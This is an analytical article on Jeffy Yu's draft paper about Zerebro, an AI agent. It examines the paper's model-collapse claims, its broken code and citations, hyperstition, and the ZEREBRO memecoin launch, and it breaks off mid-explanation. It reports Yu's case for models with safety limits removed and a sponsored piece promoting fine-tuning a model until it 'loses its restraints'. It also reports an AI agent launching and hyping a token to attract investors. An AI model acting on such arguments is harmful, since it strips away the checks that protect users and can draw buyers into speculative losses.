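# Jeffy Yu's Zerebro paper on model collapse, entropy and hyperstition

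## What Zerebro was and what the paper describes

*Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) is an eleven-page draft paper by Jeffy Yu about Zerebro, an AI agent that Yu built with Agustín "Tint" Cortes. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions. Zerebro mainly wrote and published social media posts, but it also made pictures out of typed characters and sold them as digital collectibles. It had its own cryptocurrency token, ZEREBRO, which was a memecoin, meaning that its price depended mainly on attention and shared jokes. The draft was submitted to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review, on 29 October 2024, days after the token's launch. The copy there is stamped 31 October.

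Yu claims that the variety in what people write to Zerebro protects it from model collapse, the gradual loss of accuracy and variety in models trained on text generated by earlier models. Yu also claims that Zerebro spreads hyperstition, or fictions that become real partly because people pass them on and act on them.

Yu names "GPT-o1" as co-author, presumably meaning o1, a model that OpenAI had released in preview that September. The catalogue record lists only Yu, with the comment "11 pages, draft". In a notice at the end of the paper, Yu credits GPT-based tools with improving the draft's clarity, structure and flow, and leaves responsibility for the ideas with "the authors", one of whom is a GPT model. So it is hard to know how much of the text a model wrote. Naming a model as an author had a precedent in Yu's own reference list, which includes an essay by Andy Ayrey and "C. Opus", Anthropic's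 model Claude Opus.

The paper is also partly a product announcement. Its last section before the references lists planned features, including financial products built around the ZEREBRO token, which Yu expected to increase the token's "market relevance". Yu therefore had an interest in the system looking impressive, though that is no reason to dismiss the technical description.

### The ideas behind the first claim

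A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Pinecone, the company whose database Zerebro used, describes fine-tuning as adapting a general model to the data of one field. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it affects every later reply.

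Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable the model's draws are. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the answer comes out in bits. Suppose that a bot has four possible replies to a greeting, and gives one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each. The common reply contributes 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.36 bits. Each rare reply contributes 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits, and the total is 1.36. The table compares this bot with a more varied one and a more repetitive one. Its last column, 2 to the power H, is the number of equally likely replies that would be just as hard to predict.

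| Probabilities of the four replies | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

The third bot still has four possible replies, but someone talking to it would hardly notice. High entropy doesn't imply quality. Text made by picking words from a dictionary at random would have higher entropy than any novelist's writing. Yu uses "entropy" more loosely, to mean the variety and unpredictability that people bring to a conversation, and considers this human input the source of useful entropy. Zerebro's training does not target entropy directly.

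Model collapse happens when models train, generation after generation, on the output of their predecessors. The standard reference is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature*. Rare material disappears first, largely because of arithmetic. If a new model trains on 100 replies drawn from an old one, a reply with a 10% chance on each draw will almost certainly appear among them; the chance that it doesn't is about 1 in 38,000. A reply with a 1% chance will be missing 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). If it is missing, the new model has no example of it to learn from, and neither does any later model that trains only on the new one's output. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* treats model collapse as a fall in entropy, which is consistent with this, as the distribution moves down the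 table from one generation to the next.

Mode collapse sounds similar to model collapse but has a different cause. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, which can make a model settle on the few answers that raters tend to like. This is the change from the second row of the table to the third. It can happen after a single round of training, even without machine-written text. When people complain that all chatbots sound the same, mode collapse is usually the better explanation. Yu's argument is about model collapse, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

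### How a conversation is supposed to reach the memory store

The other half of Yu's argument depends on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The program looks up stored texts that seem relevant to the current message and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. RAG does not change the model's weights.

To find relevant texts, the program needs a way to compare meanings, and for this it uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a passage, in such a way that passages with related meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002*, the documentation page for the embedding model that Yu chose, describes the numbers as a way to measure how related two pieces of text are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and looks at the angle between two arrows:

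similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. The real lists are far longer, but the calculation is the same.

Zerebro, as Yu describes it, is built around a language model that the program calls over the internet. Yu mentions GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, only as an example. The model was fine-tuned on two bodies of text. The first consists of what Yu calls "schizophrenic responses". Yu doesn't say whether people with schizophrenia wrote them, other people wrote them in imitation, or a model generated them. Yu's stated aim was to make the replies diverse and unpredictable, and "schizophrenic" seems to be internet shorthand for disjointed, free-associating prose more than a diagnosis.

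The second body of text is the Infinite Backrooms, transcripts Ayrey published of AI models talking to each other with no person involved. This is an odd choice for a system meant to resist model collapse, because collapse starts with training models on machine-written text. One round of fine-tuning on a striking set of transcripts is very different from the repeated retraining that produces collapse, and curated machine text can be useful. Still, any protection against collapse has to come from another part of the design, and Yu looks to the memory store for it.

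The memory store is a database of past conversations, hosted by Pinecone. When someone writes to Zerebro, the program turns the message into an embedding and searches the database for the five stored passages with the closest embeddings. It adds these to the prompt, and the model writes a reply. The program then posts the reply and stores the new exchange for later searches. Zerebro posted on Twitter, Telegram and Warpcast, an app for a social network popular with cryptocurrency users.

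Yu also describes monitoring likes, shares and comments to guide "iterative content refinement". This could mean, for example, that a person read the numbers and edited the prompt, or that a script picked out popular posts for another round of fine-tuning. Only fine-tuning would change the model itself. It would also carry some risk of mode collapse, since likes are a kind of human rating.

Yu's list of planned features includes a single memory covering Telegram, Twitter and Warpcast, along with more accurate retrieval. In October 2024, then, Zerebro presumably stored each platform's conversations separately, so any one conversation drew on narrower input than the phrase "human interactions" might suggest.

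Besides posting, Zerebro generated artworks and minted them on Polygon, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Minting creates a ledger entry that represents the work and that people can buy and sell. According to Yu, small programs on the blockchain handled the sales without human intervention. Yu says that creating the token also involved software that let an AI model operate a computer. On this basis, Yu calls Zerebro the first "cross-chain" AI, meaning one that works with several blockchains, but offers only "our research" as support. Yu also argues that models with their safety limits removed can be useful for creative work, if only vetted users can access them.

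Outside descriptions add little to the paper. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, has a short profile of Zerebro that matches the paper down to the names of the database and the embedding model. CoinDesk also describes the system as dynamically learning from human data, which overstates what it did. When a person told Zerebro something new, the system added a passage to a database without changing the model, and that passage affected a later reply only if it was among the five closest matches.

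### The printed code

Alea Research's *Hyperstition*, a piece on crypto AI agents, mentions that Zerebro's code was not open source. Outsiders can therefore check only one part of the memory store, the short Python listing in the paper, which does not work.

The main fault in Yu's listing is that its index is set to the wrong length for its embeddings. Before storing embeddings in Pinecone, a developer has to create an index, a searchable table for lists of one fixed length. Yu's listing creates an index for lists of 768 numbers, but the model it names to produce the lists, text-embedding-ada-002, returns 1,536 numbers. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *New and improved embedding model* (2022), gives this length. So does Pinecone's *text-embedding-ada-002*, a page of instructions for using the two products together, where the sample code sets the index to 1,536.

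Pinecone rejects a list that is the wrong length rather than trimming or padding it. In *Vector dimension does not match the dimension of the index*, a thread on the company's forum, sjai (2023) had created an index of length 8, tried to store embeddings from the same OpenAI model, and got an error message giving the two mismatched lengths. A reply advised creating a new index, because an index's length is fixed once it is created. Another developer in the thread had a list of 1,409 numbers for an index of length 1,536, and it was also rejected.

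Yu's listing, run as printed, would therefore fail to store even one conversation. A search would fail too, because the query is also a list of 1,536 numbers.

A reader with up-to-date software would not get that far, because the listing imports `embeddings_utils`, a module that OpenAI dropped from its Python library in version 1.0. Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x* dates the change to 6 November 2023, almost a year before the paper. mml458 (2023) complained on OpenAI's forum that the import had stopped working after three months without trouble, and another user pointed out the following February that a document with instructions still included it. The listing also connects to Pinecone with `pinecone.init`, a command the company removed in version 3.0 of its library. Hamon explains the replacement in *Pinecone Python SDK v3.0.0 Migration Guide*.

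These outdated commands are a minor problem. Many working systems use old libraries, and both lines would work with the right versions installed. But changing versions wouldn't fix the wrong index length, because Pinecone's servers would still reject the request.

The fault shows that the listing is not a copy of working code, but Zerebro may still have had a memory. The fix is to change one number, and a programmer who hit the error would probably find it in minutes. The listing may be a sketch typed for the paper, or something a language model produced from old tutorials. Many open embedding models return 768 numbers, so the figure could easily be left over from an example written for one of those. The memory store is the part of the design that is supposed to hold off model collapse, and the paper's only evidence that it existed in the form described is Yu's word.

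### The reference list

The citations have similar problems. Yu cites the *Nature* article on model collapse by Shumailov and colleagues as "Model collapse in generative models", but its actual title is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The six authors and the DOI, the article's permanent online identifier, are correct, so the link still leads to the right article.

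The only entry relevant to the "schizophrenic" training data has similar errors. Yu ends the title with "hemispheric asymmetry of language" and gives the pages as 271–279. The actual article is Folley and Park's *Verbal creativity and schizotypal personality in relation to prefrontal hemispheric laterality* (2005), on pages 271–282. The DOI is also correct here.

The correct title matters more here because it better describes the research. Schizotypal personality is a set of traits, such as unusual beliefs and loosely connected thinking, that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia and that many healthy people have to some degree. A later review, *Cognitive Processes and Resting-State Functional Neuroimaging Findings in High Schizotypal Individuals*, reports that people with strong schizotypal traits in this experiment had more activity in the right prefrontal cortex than the comparison group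 during a creativity task that called for many different ideas. The review's four studies of this type had 98 participants in total. This is some support for a link between schizotypal traits and how people's brains work during creative tasks, but it isn't evidence that fine-tuning a language model on disjointed text makes the model more creative or keeps its output diverse.

Two other articles that Yu cites may not exist. Yu attributes one, on the causes of memecoins' success, to the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, and the other, on NFTs (the blockchain entries that stand for artworks) and the creative industries, to *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Searches for the two titles find neither. This doesn't prove that the articles don't exist, particularly as Yu garbled the titles of two that do. But they are the only entries about cryptocurrency in the reference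 list, so the financial side of the paper has very little scholarship that a reader can locate.

Language models of the time often made this kind of mistake when writing citations from memory, giving a correct identifier with a plausible but wrong title. Yu had acknowledged using a language model for the draft, though people make such mistakes too. In a notice at the end, Yu did warn readers that the sources were "currently undergoing active revision for accuracy" and promised to check every citation thoroughly for the final version.

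## Whether human input and a growing memory prevent model collapse

Yu makes the case against model collapse in pieces spread over several sections of the paper. In order, they are:

1. A model that trains on model-written text loses rare cases first, and then becomes narrow.
2. What people write is varied and unpredictable.
3. Zerebro's memory store keeps taking in new conversations with people.
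4. Retrieval puts some of that conversation into the prompt for each reply.
5. So Zerebro's output stays varied and the model doesn't collapse.

The last step is the weak point, because the collapse Yu describes happens in training, while the remedy is applied in the prompt. But good research supports the general idea that a supply of human text holds off collapse.

### What fresh data does

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text that its previous version had written. When they mixed a random 10% of the original human text into each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when they added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it. Yu's system also adds to its memory store without removing anything.

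A small calculation shows why a little fresh data helps so much. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The new variance is slightly too small on average, because the 100 numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the current curve's mean. The expected loss is 1% per generation, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

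Now let 10 of every 100 numbers come from the original curve. If the original variance is 1, and we ignore any drift of the mean, the expected variance V follows

V(next) = 0.99 × (0.9 V + 0.1)

and settles at 0.099/0.109, or about 91%. Even with one fresh number in every 100 it would settle near 50% instead of shrinking towards zero.

Statisticians often correct for the 1% loss by dividing by 99 instead of 100. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the curve still narrows to nothing with this correction. The average variance across runs stays level only because a few runs have very large variances, while a typical run still loses about 1% per generation.

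Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the effect on language by training chains of simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model predicts a word from the two before it, and its training text mixed fresh sentences from the book with the previous model's output. The table compares the results after twelve generations with the start of the chain. Rare words are those outside the 1,000 most common. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 100 means that predicting the next word is as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely words.

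| Training text in each generation | Rare words still present | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model's output only | 20% | 7.7 times higher |
| 10% fresh text | 49% | 2.8 times higher |
| 30% fresh text | 75% | 1.6 times higher |
| 50% fresh text | 86% | 1.3 times higher |
| All past text kept | 100% | 1.3 times higher |

The 10% of text that is fresh contains only 15% of the rare words. The chain keeps 49% of them because each generation also copies many of the rare words that arrived in earlier generations.

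Researchers disagree about how much human text is enough, partly because they mean different things by "preventing collapse". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a difference, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions are not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. In the bell-curve example, 1% fresh data prevents total collapse, but half the variance is still lost. A model can also avoid degenerating yet gain nothing from more data.

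### Memory and weights

All of these results concern what goes into training, whereas retrieval only changes the prompt. If nobody retrains Zerebro's model on its own output, the weights can't collapse, with or without the memory store. If somebody does, adding five passages to a prompt won't restore what the weights have lost. So retrieval neither causes nor prevents model collapse in the sense that Yu takes from Shumailov and colleagues. Yu blurs the distinction between training and retrieval by calling the contents of the memory database "training data".

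Yu mentions "hybrid training regimens" that combine human and AI-generated text. If this means the team regularly fine-tuned the model on stored conversations, then the research above applies directly and Yu has a good argument. But Yu gives no schedule or proportions. The proportions matter because a high share of synthetic data in each round is one of the factors that bring collapse on sooner, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Each stored exchange presumably contains both a person's message and Zerebro's reply, so perhaps half of the store was machine-written.

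The risk of collapse was probably small anyway. Le also ran the experiment with OPT-125m, resetting the model to its original weights before each round of fine-tuning. With no fresh text, the chain kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, while chance losses alone would have left 33%. Le's likely explanation is that the original weights act as a reserve. A commercial model fine-tuned once or twice has a similar reserve.

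A better defence of the memory store would concern the system's behaviour rather than its weights. Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, applies the idea of collapse to behaviour, meaning the replies a system would give with its current weights, prompt and memories. On this view, a system with frozen weights can still collapse if it takes its own output as input, and an outside source of variety, which Chen calls an entropy reservoir, can prevent this. Human feedback and retrieval both count as reservoirs. This is close to what Yu seems to have had in mind, and is the best theoretical support for it.

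The guarantee is weak, though. Chen proves that entropy can't fall below the reservoir's entropy times its share of the mix, minus an error term. Suppose the reservoir is human conversation, with a 10% share and an entropy of 2 bits, like the bot with four equally likely replies in the earlier table. The floor is then at most 0.2 bits, which is lower than the entropy of the bot that gave the same reply 97% of the time.

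Chen also predicts that agents drawing mainly on their own memories will become formulaic. Chen's experiments, on self-training language models, image generators and a control task, don't test that prediction. Druck and Smith (2026) come close to testing it in *RAG Collapse*. They asked models such as GPT-5.2 the same question ten times per round, with web pages in the prompt. Then they had the model expand some of its answers into articles, which they made available as sources for later rounds. Although they did no retraining, 79.6% of their 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. For a question like "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", collapse meant that all ten answers named exactly the same people.

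In the version most like Zerebro, model-written articles joined the original pages in a searchable pool, and the program retrieved the ten most relevant passages. Of 101 comparison questions, 2% had collapsed at the start and 77% by the end. A control without the model-written articles did not collapse.

This doesn't refute Yu. Druck and Smith told the models to answer from the sources, which encourages copying more than a prompt for a joking social media account would. They also added no new human pages during a run, while people wrote to Zerebro all the time. Still, the result is a bad sign for a memory that fills up with a model's own replies. However, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that models gave significantly more diverse output with retrieval than without it, though it warned that the benefit may depend on the database staying human-written.

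### Choosing the closest matches

Yu says the system prioritises "varied and high-entropy data points", but the printed code has no step that does this. It stores whatever text it receives and retrieves it by similarity alone.

The five passages added to each prompt are also a very small sample. If an unusual kind of remark makes up 1% of the store, a random draw of five would miss it 95% of the time (0.99^5). The remark stays in the store, so the loss isn't permanent as it is in training, but it rarely influences a reply. Choosing the closest matches instead of a random five may reduce variety further. When somebody writes "good morning", the closest matches are other people's good mornings and Zerebro's replies to them, which give the model up to five of its own earlier greetings to imitate.

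Developers can add a step that accepts somewhat less close matches to get more variety. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether such steps help. Better retrieval may not be enough either. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) found that retrieving more varied text did not by itself produce more varied answers, because the model kept returning to the same few answers. So even if step 4 of Yu's argument is true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow.

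### Entropy and fidelity

Model collapse is a loss of fidelity to the original data as well as a loss of variety, and more entropy doesn't always mean more fidelity. Suppose that people answer a greeting in four ways with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A bot that uses the four answers equally often has more entropy than the people do, 2 bits against 1.36. But it is a worse model of them. The standard measure of the mismatch, with p for the people's probabilities and q for the bot's, is

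Σ p log₂ (p/q) = 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits

per reply. A bot that matched the people's proportions would score 0, with less entropy.

This is a problem for the idea that fine-tuning on "schizophrenic responses" protects Zerebro. Such text may well make the output stranger, but strangeness doesn't preserve the original distribution. Le tried something similar, with a filter that favoured rare words when choosing which of a model's samples to train on. After twelve generations the chain had kept 56% of its rare words, against 20% without the filter, but its perplexity on human text had grown 12.3 times, against 7.7 times without it.

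Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Surprise*, got better results from choosing unusual text. They fine-tuned models on the documents that the model predicted least well, and this limited collapse about as well as using only human text. This may have worked better than Le's filter because their pool included the original human documents, so selecting unusual text could bring human text back in, whereas Le's filter had only the model's own output to choose from. The result is somewhat encouraging for Yu's approach, but it depends on a selection step and repeated training, and Yu documents neither.

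### The three diversity experiments

Yu reports three experiments on whether Zerebro's output stays varied.

In the self-dialogue experiment, named after the Infinite Backrooms, Zerebro talked to itself and stored the conversations in its memory, where later turns could retrieve them. Yu planned to assess diversity, coherence and how well rare cases survived over many generations. Yu reports that Zerebro "successfully maintained diverse and coherent content across numerous generations" and attributes this partly to "the inherent entropy of human interactions".

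The self-dialogue experiment had no human interactions. Zerebro stored its own text, so the experiment removed the human input that is supposed to prevent collapse. The memory may have held earlier conversations with people, and retrieval could have brought some of them back, but their share would keep falling. If the memory starts with 1,000 passages from people and Zerebro adds 9,000 of its own, the human share falls to 10%. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) proves that self-training leads to collapse when the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. The result does not apply to systems with a lasting outside supply. Zenil's proof is about training, but if Yu's reasoning carries over from training to memory, Zenil's should too. If Zerebro stayed varied in the self-dialogue experiment, that would then count against Yu's explanation, because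 there was no new human input.

Yu reports "high engagement rates" for Zerebro's posts in the social media experiment and concludes that the flow of human messages prevented homogenisation. Engagement is a poor measure of variety, because repetitive posts can also be popular.

The art experiment was supposed to score pictures for uniqueness, appeal and variety. Yu says they were unique, pleasing and highly diverse. Uniqueness would not rule out collapse even if someone had measured it, because a collapsed model can also produce unusual pictures. Boutet de Monvel (2026), in *Model Collapse*, describes a 2023 video by the artist Ègor Kraft, who retrained an image generator on its own pictures, starting from a request for a single chair on a white background. After six rounds there was no chair left, only abstract, noisy shapes.

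Yu gives no sample sizes or diversity scores for any of the three, and no comparison system, such as the same model with its memory switched off. Without a comparison, readers couldn't attribute even a high diversity score to the memory store.

### The blandness that Zerebro was meant to cure

Zerebro's promoters had a different complaint about AI models. Blockworks' *Zerebro*, a sponsored article, says that modern models "often fall short in creativity" and blames "corporate-imposed guardrails". It proposes "freebasing", or fine-tuning a model on material such as Gen Z slang and posts from Reddit and 4chan until it loses its restraints.

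This is much closer to mode collapse, since chatbots are already bland when companies release them. According to the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, mode collapse persists because each answer looks better on its own and the sameness only shows up across many answers. Hu and colleagues review work from 2025 that supports the link with human ratings, since the preference data systematically reward typical answers.

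Other writers use "model collapse" and "mode collapse" loosely. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a project description from the research group EleutherAI, has "model collapse" in its title but is about chatbots' lack of variety after fine-tuning, such as ChatGPT's tendency to repeat a handful of jokes. The forum post *you are not immune to mode collapse* notes that people have also used "mode collapse" for the effects of training on AI output.

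Most remedies for mode collapse have drawbacks. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, does little once a few answers have nearly all the probability. Hu and colleagues report that retraining with a reward for variety works, but it is expensive and requires access to the weights. Asking for variety in the prompt often lowers quality. Hu and colleagues' own system has the model list the viewpoints it has already covered, find one it missed and search for material on it. This roughly doubled diversity with no noticeable loss of quality.

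Fine-tuning on odd text could plausibly help here, since it moves the model away from the polite, typical answers that raters like. This would have been a more promising claim for Yu than the one about model collapse, but it would also have needed measurements.

### A test of Yu's claim

A proper test would start with a model whose weights are open, so that researchers can read its probabilities as well as its replies. They would run four copies with different memories:

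- no memory
- people's messages only
- full exchanges, including the model's replies, as in Zerebro
- the model's own text only

In each of 30 rounds, the copies with human input would receive the same batch of new messages from people. The researchers would then send every copy the same 100 test messages each round and collect 20 replies to each message, without storing the replies. The copy with no memory is the essential comparison. Its weights and prompt never change, so the variety of its replies should stay level throughout.

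Researchers could measure variety by the average distance between the embeddings of replies to the same message, as Hu and colleagues do. They could measure fidelity by how well each copy predicts people's real replies to the test messages, including the rare ones. Raters who don't know which copy wrote each reply should judge quality, since random words would score well on variety. Druck and Smith found that different answers survived each time they repeated a simulation, so every condition needs several runs.

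If Yu is right about memory, the copy that stores full exchanges should stay more varied than the copy with no memory, without losing fidelity, and the copy that stores only its own text should become less varied. If storing full exchanges does no better than having no memory, the memory isn't adding variety. Another run with five random passages instead of the five closest would show whether the retrieval method is the cause.

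To test the claim about model collapse, the researchers would repeat the experiment, fine-tuning each copy every few rounds on a fixed, published mix of human and machine text. The copy with no memory would train only on its own replies. With frozen weights, one run of all four copies requires 240,000 test replies. Druck and Smith made more than a million model calls for their study, many involving whole articles.

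## Hyperstition, from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit to the Zerebro token

Yu's second claim is that Zerebro spreads hyperstition. The word is about 25 years older than Zerebro and comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of academics, students and artists formed at Warwick University, in England, in 1995. The group mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music and an invented occult mythology, and wrote much of its theory as stories.

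According to Monoskop's encyclopedia entry *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit*, Sadie Plant and Nick Land, both Warwick academics, founded the group. Other members included the critic Mark Fisher, the writer Kodwo Eshun and the musician Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9. As Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* describes, Land later moved to the far right, which is partly why he is now the best known of them.

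The group soon left Warwick. Urbanomic, which published Land's collected essays, calls it a "rogue unit" whose activities disturbed the philosophy department and led to its termination. When the music journalist Simon Reynolds profiled the group in 1999, in an article that appeared online as *Renegade Academia* (2009), its members were working from an office on the main street of nearby Leamington Spa.

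### What the CCRU meant

The CCRU's *Lemurian Time War* loosely defines hyperstition as "fictions that make themselves real". The text is a fiction presented as the testimony of an informant. In it, the novelist William Burroughs visits a private library in 1958 and finds an old book that he will not write until 1987. A pirate had already used the book as his guide around 1700. The story credits the concept of hyperstition to the Cthulhu Club, an invented society devoted to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft.

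The CCRU's *Glossary* adds that hyperstition works through fictions that travel in time and makes "a call to the Old Ones", Lovecraft's monstrous ancient gods. These parts of the definition are hard to apply to a cryptocurrency.

Land gave a plainer explanation in *Hyperstition: An Introduction* (2009), an interview with Delphi Carstens, who had asked for something that an academic supervisor could understand. Land calls hyperstition "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". In positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause. One of Land's examples is cyberspace, an idea from fiction that helped attract the investment that made it a technical and social reality. Land also argues that believers treated Jerusalem as a holy city with a special destiny, and so brought about the political and cultural investment that gave it one.

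A superstition, in Land's terms, is merely a false belief. People who avoid walking under ladders don't make ladders unlucky.

A meme, in Richard Dawkins's original sense, is any unit of culture that spreads by imitation. Carstens's *Hyperstition* (2010) compares memes and hyperstitions but treats hyperstitions as a special category. A meme such as a catchy tune can spread around the world without making anything true. Yu is less strict, writing that hyperstition can occur when AI-generated content influences people's beliefs and actions. By that test, a successful soap advertisement is hyperstition even if its claims about the soap are false.

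Hyperstition is harder to distinguish from an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, since Land also calls it the experimental science of such prophecies. The online magazine 421 uses the example of a bank run. People hear that a bank is in trouble and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the trouble. The rumour and the run are separate events, and the rumour comes first. A hyperstition is supposed to cause its own emergence through a loop in time, like the killer machine in *The Terminator* that comes back from the future to protect its existence.

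*Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on Land's theory of time, says this rests on two premises, that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. In *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, Avanessian and Hennig likewise say hyperstition rests on a view of time "as grounded in the future". But Land's own examples don't require this view of time, because the fiction about cyberspace came before the investment and ordinary causes are enough to explain what happened.

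The CCRU's attitude to belief is more useful for thinking about memecoins than Yu's phrase "collective belief". *Lemurian Time War* recommends "positive unbelief", which means acting on a story while treating it as provisional. A bank run needs people who take the rumour seriously, but someone can buy a joke token without believing the joke, as long as they expect another buyer to come along.

One of the CCRU's inventions has since come true in a small way. Its stories mention a Miskatonic Virtual University, named after a university in Lovecraft's fiction. The virtual university still doesn't exist, but in 2024 a real publisher called Miskatonic Virtual University Press reissued the group's pamphlets as *Abstract Culture*. The book lists the press's locations as London, Ontario, and Arkham, Massachusetts, a town Lovecraft made up.

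### What Yu changed

Yu describes hyperstition as "coined within the field of speculative realism by Nick Land" and cites *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of Land's essays. Speculative realism is a loose movement of philosophers interested in what the world is like apart from human thought. The movement takes its name from a 2007 workshop in London, but the CCRU had already published a special issue called *Digital Hyperstition* in spring 1999. Two of the workshop's speakers, Ray Brassier and Iain Hamilton Grant, had studied at Warwick, which may explain the confusion.

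Crediting Land alone is more common and may also be a mistake. Carstens and Kris Yotam's wiki both trace the definition to Land in a 1995 publication called the *Catacomic*. That date looks doubtful, because the CCRU counted its own existence only from October 1995 and its *Writings 1997-2003* (2015) starts two years later. The foreword to that book also says that nobody is in a position to accept attribution for the group's work. Avanessian and Hennig credit the CCRU as a whole. Martel (2021), in *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, finds the word's origins "cloudy" and sees no real evidence even for the usual view that it is a play on "superstition". The safest attribution is to the CCRU, by 1999, with Land as the main person to explain the term afterwards.

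Yu kept the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit's idea of a feedback loop, in which a story spreads, people act on it, and the results help it spread further. He left out the unit's monsters and time travel.

Yu also left out Land's view of capitalism, a stranger omission because it would have helped the paper. Land told Carstens that capitalism "incarnates hyperstitional dynamics" more intensely than anything else, by turning financial speculation into a force in history. A mock review in the CCRU's collected writings treats the American stock market bubble of the late 1990s as a hyperstition. Its joke is that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, calls the bubble "irrational exuberance" while an ancient book of demons has its own names for it. Yu's paper is therefore most faithful to the CCRU when it applies hyperstition to markets, though it doesn't mention the precedent.

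Without the theory of time, Yu's hyperstition is a self-fulfilling prophecy that spreads on social media, which makes it less original but easier to test.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

A closer source for Yu's idea is Andy Ayrey, whose Infinite Backrooms transcripts supplied some of Zerebro's training text. Ayrey's essay with Claude Opus, *When AIs Play God(se)*, is about a joke religion based on Goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey also created Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posted about the same joke on Twitter. In October 2024 somebody launched a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Fortune (2024) reports that it "rapidly gained popularity".

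Yu cites GOAT as proof that AI-generated stories can have "tangible economic impacts". GOAT was also the model for Zerebro's business. Alea Research reports that Truth Terminal inspired Cortes to get back in touch with Yu, a former colleague from a cryptocurrency education start-up, and that the two then created Zerebro.

GOAT is a better example of hyperstition than Zerebro. The joke religion existed before the coin, and someone other than its author then acted on it. Zerebro's founders had already seen a token succeed because of an AI agent's posts. They may have set off another feedback loop, but it doesn't take much theory to explain why they copied a profitable formula.

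### The launch and the valuations

ZEREBRO began on pump.fun, a website where people can create memecoins easily and cheaply. An automated process sets each token's price according to demand (Bloomberg, 2024). In Yu's account, Zerebro received a wallet holding a little SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay the fees. Zerebro then used computer-control software from OthersideAI to choose the token's name, symbol and supply, fill in the form and submit it.

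Zerebro then promoted the token with memes on its social media accounts. Yu says this drew in investors through "collective belief and herd behavior" and "psychological anchoring". Anchoring normally means that the first number people see influences their later estimates. Yu uses it to mean linking the token to popular stories, which supposedly made it look valuable and trustworthy. Yu provides no log or recording of the launch and no survey of buyers.

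Alea Research dates the token's launch to 25 October 2024, citing pump.fun. This is the only exact launch date with a direct source, and it fits with Yu having submitted a paper describing the token on 29 October. TokenRadar, a token-tracking site, gives only late 2024 for the launch and mentions a first exchange listing on 10 November, which can't be the launch date because Yu had already submitted the paper.

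Estimates of the token's market capitalisation, its latest price times its supply, vary widely:

| Market capitalisation | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Abstract in the arXiv listing | Late October 2024 |
| $13 million | Text of the paper | Late October 2024 |
| $22 million | A later essay by Yu | After the paper |
| Almost $700 million at the peak, then above $300 million | Alea Research | Undated, probably around the end of 2024 |
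| $6 million | TokenRadar | Undated, January 2025 or later |

The first two figures come from the same submission, *Memes, Markets, and Machines*. The abstract in the listing mentions $3 million after the token moved to Raydium, an automated exchange on Solana, but the abstract printed in the paper has no figure. Yu may have written the two figures on different days of a fast rise, but doesn't date either.

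### What the price can show

A market capitalisation of $13 million doesn't mean investors put in $13 million. Exchanges like Raydium often set prices from a pool of tokens and money. The price is the amount of money in the pool divided by the number of tokens in it, and each trade keeps the product of the two amounts constant, apart from fees.

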